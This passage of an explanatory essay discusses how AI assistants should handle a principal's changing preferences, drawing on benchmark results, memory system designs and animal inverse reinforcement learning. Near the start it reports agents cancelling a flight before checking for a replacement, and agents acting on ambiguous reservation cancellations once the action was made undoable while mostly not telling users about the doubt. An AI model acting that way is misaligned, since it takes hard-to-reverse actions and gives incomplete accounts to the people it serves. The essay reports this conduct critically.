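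An assistant can also avoid stranding its principal by leaving irreversible steps until last. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some AI agents cancelled a flight before checking whether a suitable replacement existed. The paper tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, where the agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

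The most serious difficulty is that someone has to notice the mistake before the right to undo it expires. If n is the chance of that, and an unnoticed mistake is worth 0, the reversible plan is worth 0.71 + 0.1n under jumps and 0.38 + 0.24n under drift. Under jumps, it beats the ordinary narrow plan only if n is above about 38%. A right to switch within thirty days is therefore nearly useless if the principal will be away for a year and nobody else can judge what they want. The broad plan doesn't depend on anyone noticing a mistake, which is a further advantage under drift, since people may not realise that their preferences have slowly changed.

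An undo option may also make an agent less careful. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on requests such as cancelling a customer's reservation, when the search results showed one matching reservation but gave the total as two. When the action was made reversible for 13 older models, those that had previously held back acted more often. Of the 12 that acted, 11 told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The newest models were not in this test, and they never acted on such requests when the action was irreversible. An assistant that takes a reversible action while its principal is absent should also leave a clear message saying what it did, which old answer it relied on and how long the principal has to reverse it.

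## How AI assistants treat old preferences

Tests of how AI assistants handle changing preferences mostly assume jumps. In HorizonBench, by Li and colleagues, for example, simulated users mention a life event without stating the new preference it brings. An assistant that learns from a calendar that its principal has a new job likewise knows about the event but hasn't been told what the principal now wants.

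### Remembering an answer without updating it

The November 2026 version of HorizonBench has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users. A model reads six months of a user's conversations and picks which of five replies suits the user best now. If the user's preference has changed, one of the wrong replies fits the old preference. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main test, answering 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below 20%, the score expected from guessing. Scores can fall that low because the researchers kept only questions that five models had answered wrongly without seeing the conversations.

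If a model spread its errors evenly over the four wrong replies, it would choose the outdated one in 25% of them. All 25 models chose it more often than that, in 29.2% of errors on average. The excess is fairly small. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the outdated reply on about 15% of the questions about changed preferences, compared with the 12% that evenly spread errors would have produced. All the models also did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but only by 2.7 percentage points on average, which means that much of the difficulty is unrelated to change.

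A smaller experiment gives stronger evidence that models fail to update. For 200 questions, the researchers kept only the conversations that expressed the old preference, mentioned the event or expressed the new preference. This did not improve accuracy. GPT-6 Astra scored 27.0%, compared with 28.5% on the full history, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 58.0%, compared with 63.5%, which suggests that the models had not just lost track of what the user said. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised their accuracy by 22 and 11 points respectively. A paraphrase that never named the new preference worked almost as well, so the models were not just matching words. They had the relevant facts but failed to work out what the event implied. Even with the extra sentence, GPT-6 Astra still got about half of the questions wrong, so this failure explains only part of its errors.

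People can usually infer the new preference from the old one and the conversation about the event. At least two of the three people on a panel chose the intended new preference in 86.7% of 60 cases. Their task was easier than the models' because they chose among five short descriptions of preferences instead of five full replies.

A model can also recognise that something has changed and still act as if it had not. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without openly contradicting it. In one, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. The researchers asked each model directly whether the old fact still held, made a neutral request (such as for a commuting plan), and made a request that took the old fact for granted (such as for a bike maintenance plan). The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave these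 results:

| How the later remark affects the old fact | Direct question | Neutral request | Request that assumes the old fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| It concerns the same fact, such as where the user lives | 92% | 71% | 30% |
| It affects the old fact indirectly, as the broken leg does | 69% | 55% | 14% |

The last column matters most when the principal is absent, because old instructions often depend on facts that may have changed. If the principal asked in January to have their bike serviced every spring, the instruction only makes sense while they still ride it.

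*STALE* sometimes treats weak evidence as proof. In one example, a user who has grown used to life in Portland later mentions that dry heat drove a bark scorpion indoors and into their boot. *STALE* counts it as correct to conclude that the user no longer lives in Portland, but they could be on holiday. The cyclist's broken leg will heal, so they may want the old commute back within months, much as hospital patients' wishes about treatment returned to what they had been. In both cases, an assistant should become less sure of the old fact without discarding it.

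Every scenario in *STALE* contains a change, so its scores do not show how often a system would abandon a preference that still holds. HorizonBench includes unchanged preferences, but 59% of its questions are about changed ones. That is a far larger share than an assistant would meet in practice if, as the HorizonBench researchers found, only 17.5% of planned events change people's preferences. Neither test requires a model to estimate how likely the old preference is to hold, so neither can show whether the model's confidence falls at the right rate.

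### What memory systems keep

Rereading months of conversation for every request takes a lot of computation, so many assistants search the history or keep notes instead. Searching by topic is a poor way to detect a changed preference. When Li and colleagues replaced the full history with ten turns chosen by keyword, similarity of meaning or recency, Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52% to between 40% and 43%. Keyword search found the conversation about the event that changed the preference for 18.5% of the questions, while a random selection of the same size would have found it for 22.1%. That conversation can have little in common with the question, as with a conversation about becoming a chief executive and a question about whether it is better to be respected or liked.

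The same weakness appears with interests that expire. Jiang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaMem-v3*, tested whether AI systems would keep relying on a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise, after it had ended. The share of answers that used the outdated interest depended heavily on the type of memory:

- GPT-5.5 with a written profile, which it revised as it read the user's activity in order, used the outdated interest in 25.7% of cases.
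- Agents that searched the user's files did so in 37% to 40%.
- GPT-5.5 with Mem0, a commercial system that stores short dated facts and retrieves those closest in topic, did so in 51.4%.

Interest in a cruise is likely to end on a known date, so neither drift nor a constant hazard describes it well. An assistant could store that date with the preference and lower its confidence when the date passes, even if it hears nothing from the principal.

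Written profiles also lose information for reasons unrelated to the user. When the researchers limited the profile to 2,048 tokens (the fragments of words that models process), 63.2% of its content survived in some form, compared with 90.8% at a limit of 8,192 tokens. These figures describe how long a note lasts in storage, which an assistant should not confuse with how long the preference lasts.

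The study also classified how 1,554 interests developed over 30 days of social-media activity. Users kept returning to 77% of them, while 13% faded, 8% were emerging and 1% were brief bursts. If fading meant that a preference had jumped, 13% in 30 days would imply a hazard of about 1.7 per year, more than 25 times the rate for a typical opinion in the General Social Survey. But people may stop clicking on a topic they still like. Each "user" in the dataset is also a composite of about ten real people with similar interests, combined to protect privacy. If one of them abruptly lost interest in a topic, the combined record might show only a slight decline, so these data cannot distinguish drift from jumps.

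### Memory that fades and memory that waits for a contradiction

A system can lower its confidence in its notes as they age, or keep full confidence in them until new evidence contradicts them.

*PEARL* includes a simple form of fading among the methods it compares. At every interaction, the system divides the variance of its estimates by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. Applied to the running example, this gives a variance of v₀/γⁿ after n steps, and

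C = Φ(m/√(v₀/γⁿ)).

Under the discount, the variance grows by the same percentage at each step, rather than by the same amount each year as it does under drift, so confidence in a very old answer falls much faster. But if the January answer is exact, v₀ is zero and the variance stays at zero, so confidence never falls.

Chao and colleagues built a prototype of the other design, called CUPMEM. Whenever the user says something new, a language model reviews the notes this might affect and marks each one as still active, stale, replaced or unresolved. The review extends to related topics, so news of a move can also cast doubt on a note about commuting. With GPT-4o mini as the underlying model, CUPMEM raised accuracy on *STALE* from 8.7% to 68.0%. It scored lower on neutral requests, at 32% for direct changes and 43% for indirect ones.

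Most other memory systems seem to lack such a review. LightMem, the best of the existing systems in the study, retrieved the new evidence for more than two thirds of the questions. But when that evidence first arrived, the system flagged only 3.3% of the corresponding old notes it recalled for updating. Both the old and new notes then stayed in memory, and the old one usually ranked first in the search for the direct question.

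While the principal is silent, CUPMEM has nothing to review, so its implied confidence curve is flat. This is the staircase from the section on life events with the background hazard set to zero, and it is correct only if the assistant hears of every change. The table compares the designs for a margin of 2 and a January answer with an error variance of 1, assuming that a discount applies once a day:

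| Assumption | Confidence in A after 1 year | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes stay valid until contradicted | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Discount factor of 0.999 per day | 95% | 83% | 63% |
| Discount factor of 0.99 per day | 63% | 50% | 50% |
| Drift at 1 per year | 92% | 81% | 73% |
| Jumps at 5% per year, q = ½ | 95% | 89% | 79% |

The daily discount is adapted from *PEARL*, which counts interactions instead of days, so a principal's answer would not be discounted while they were away under that design either.

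Neither design takes its rate of forgetting from data on how people change. *PEARL* tries discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999, and CUPMEM leaves the decision to a language model. HorizonBench uses human data to set how often events change its simulated users' preferences, but doesn't apply that rate to any assistant's memory. The survival curve for life events already combines the two designs, with a background hazard during silence and a further drop at each event.

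Some recommender systems assume drift instead. *MEMOIR* assumes that shoppers' tastes move smoothly and tend to keep moving in the same direction, unlike a random walk. Removing the assumption about direction changed its main ranking score from 0.0643 to 0.0644, and removing both assumptions gave 0.0642. The system's accuracy is therefore not evidence that tastes drift.

### Whether preferences settle after a change

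*PEARL*'s own method forgets selectively. It keeps a running average of its prediction errors for each person. After an unusually large error, it raises its uncertainty estimates for the features involved in that prediction and leaves the others unchanged.

The researchers tested the method on ratings that 1,500 people had given to responses from 21 language models. They reversed the ratings for half the people, so that each person's favourite response became their lowest rated. On a scale from 0 to 1, selective forgetting got an average rating of 0.641, compared with 0.616 for the same method without forgetting. Discounting everything averaged 0.614 with a factor of 0.999 and 0.581 with 0.99.

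This is a weak test of fading memory, because the discount counts everyone's interactions together. At a discount of 0.99, the variance doubles after about 70 interactions, so most of the confidence gained from one person may be gone before that person returns. The experiment also reverses all of a person's ratings at once, although the reason for forgetting selectively is that people change in some respects and not in others.

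In the test of gradual change, which affected 75% of people, preferences stopped moving after three of the ten rounds. A simple method that always picks the response with the highest predicted rating beat selective forgetting in the first round (0.664 to 0.648) and the third (0.603 to 0.595), while preferences were still moving. Selective forgetting pulled ahead only after they had settled, and led by 0.641 to 0.605 at the end. If preferences had kept drifting, it might never have pulled ahead, so the decision to leave out endless drift as unrealistic could affect which method looks best.

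The evidence on people partly supports that decision, since their opinions and attitudes to risk mostly vary around personal baselines. But Lersch's long panels showed small, lasting changes throughout life. The most realistic test would probably combine continual slow drift with occasional periods of fast change.

Selective forgetting would not help an assistant while its user is away, because the method becomes less certain only after the user gives a rating it failed to predict.

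### Learning goals that drift or switch

An assistant can also infer what someone wants from what they do. AI researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning, and they usually assume that the person's goal, or "reward function", stays fixed. Several researchers have dropped this assumption in studies of animals, some modeling rewards that drift and others modeling rewards that switch.

Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, used drift. They studied two groups of ten mice that explored a dark labyrinth with 127 junctions and endpoints for seven hours. One group was thirsty and could find water at one endpoint. The model describes the reward at location s and time t as a weighted sum of a few goals, such as reaching water or returning home:

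r(s, t) = α₁(t)u₁(s) + α₂(t)u₂(s) + …

Each u is a map of how rewarding every location is for one goal. Each weight α follows a random walk, as the principal's preference does in the drift model. The researchers chose the step size and the model's other settings by how well the model predicted journeys that were not used to fit it.

For the thirsty mice, the researchers fitted the model to 160 similar journeys and tested it on 40 others. Water was the most rewarding location at first, and home overtook it after about six seconds. The model predicted the unseen journeys much better than two methods with fixed rewards, but the researchers did not compare it with a model whose rewards switch. The model also used the same weights for all journeys at each second. If every mouse had switched abruptly from water to home, but at slightly different times, these shared weights would still have changed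 smoothly.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke et al., 2025) assumes that an animal switches between goals, each with its own reward function. Both the switches and the animal's choices can depend on what it did earlier. On simulated and real animal data, this method outperformed models that ignore history. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (2026) presents a later switching model that learns from the data how far back the relevant history goes. In predicting the unseen behaviour of ten thirsty mice in a labyrinth, it scored −0.65, compared with −0.73 for Ke et al.'s method (closer to zero is better). Both models use switches, so this comparison cannot show whether switching fits better than drift.

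*Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) addresses that question more directly. It develops a switching model as an alternative to Ashwood and colleagues' model of smooth change and applies it to several sets of animal data, including data from mice that chose repeatedly between two options. It concludes that a step function describes changes of goal better than a smooth curve does. This is some evidence that animals' moment-to-moment goals change abruptly.

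Behaviour alone often cannot show how someone's preferences have changed, because many different reward functions can explain the same actions. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this ambiguity gets worse when rewards can change, since it can then arise at every step. The paper addresses this by adding assumptions, such as preferring explanations with the fewest switches. An assistant that used this rule would tend to find jumps partly because the rule assumes them.

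The animal studies are also about temporary changes in what an animal wants, rather than lasting changes in preference. A mouse that heads home after drinking is no longer thirsty, but it will want water again later. A principal who has just eaten may likewise turn down their favourite meal, and an assistant that took this for a jump would discard a preference that still holds.
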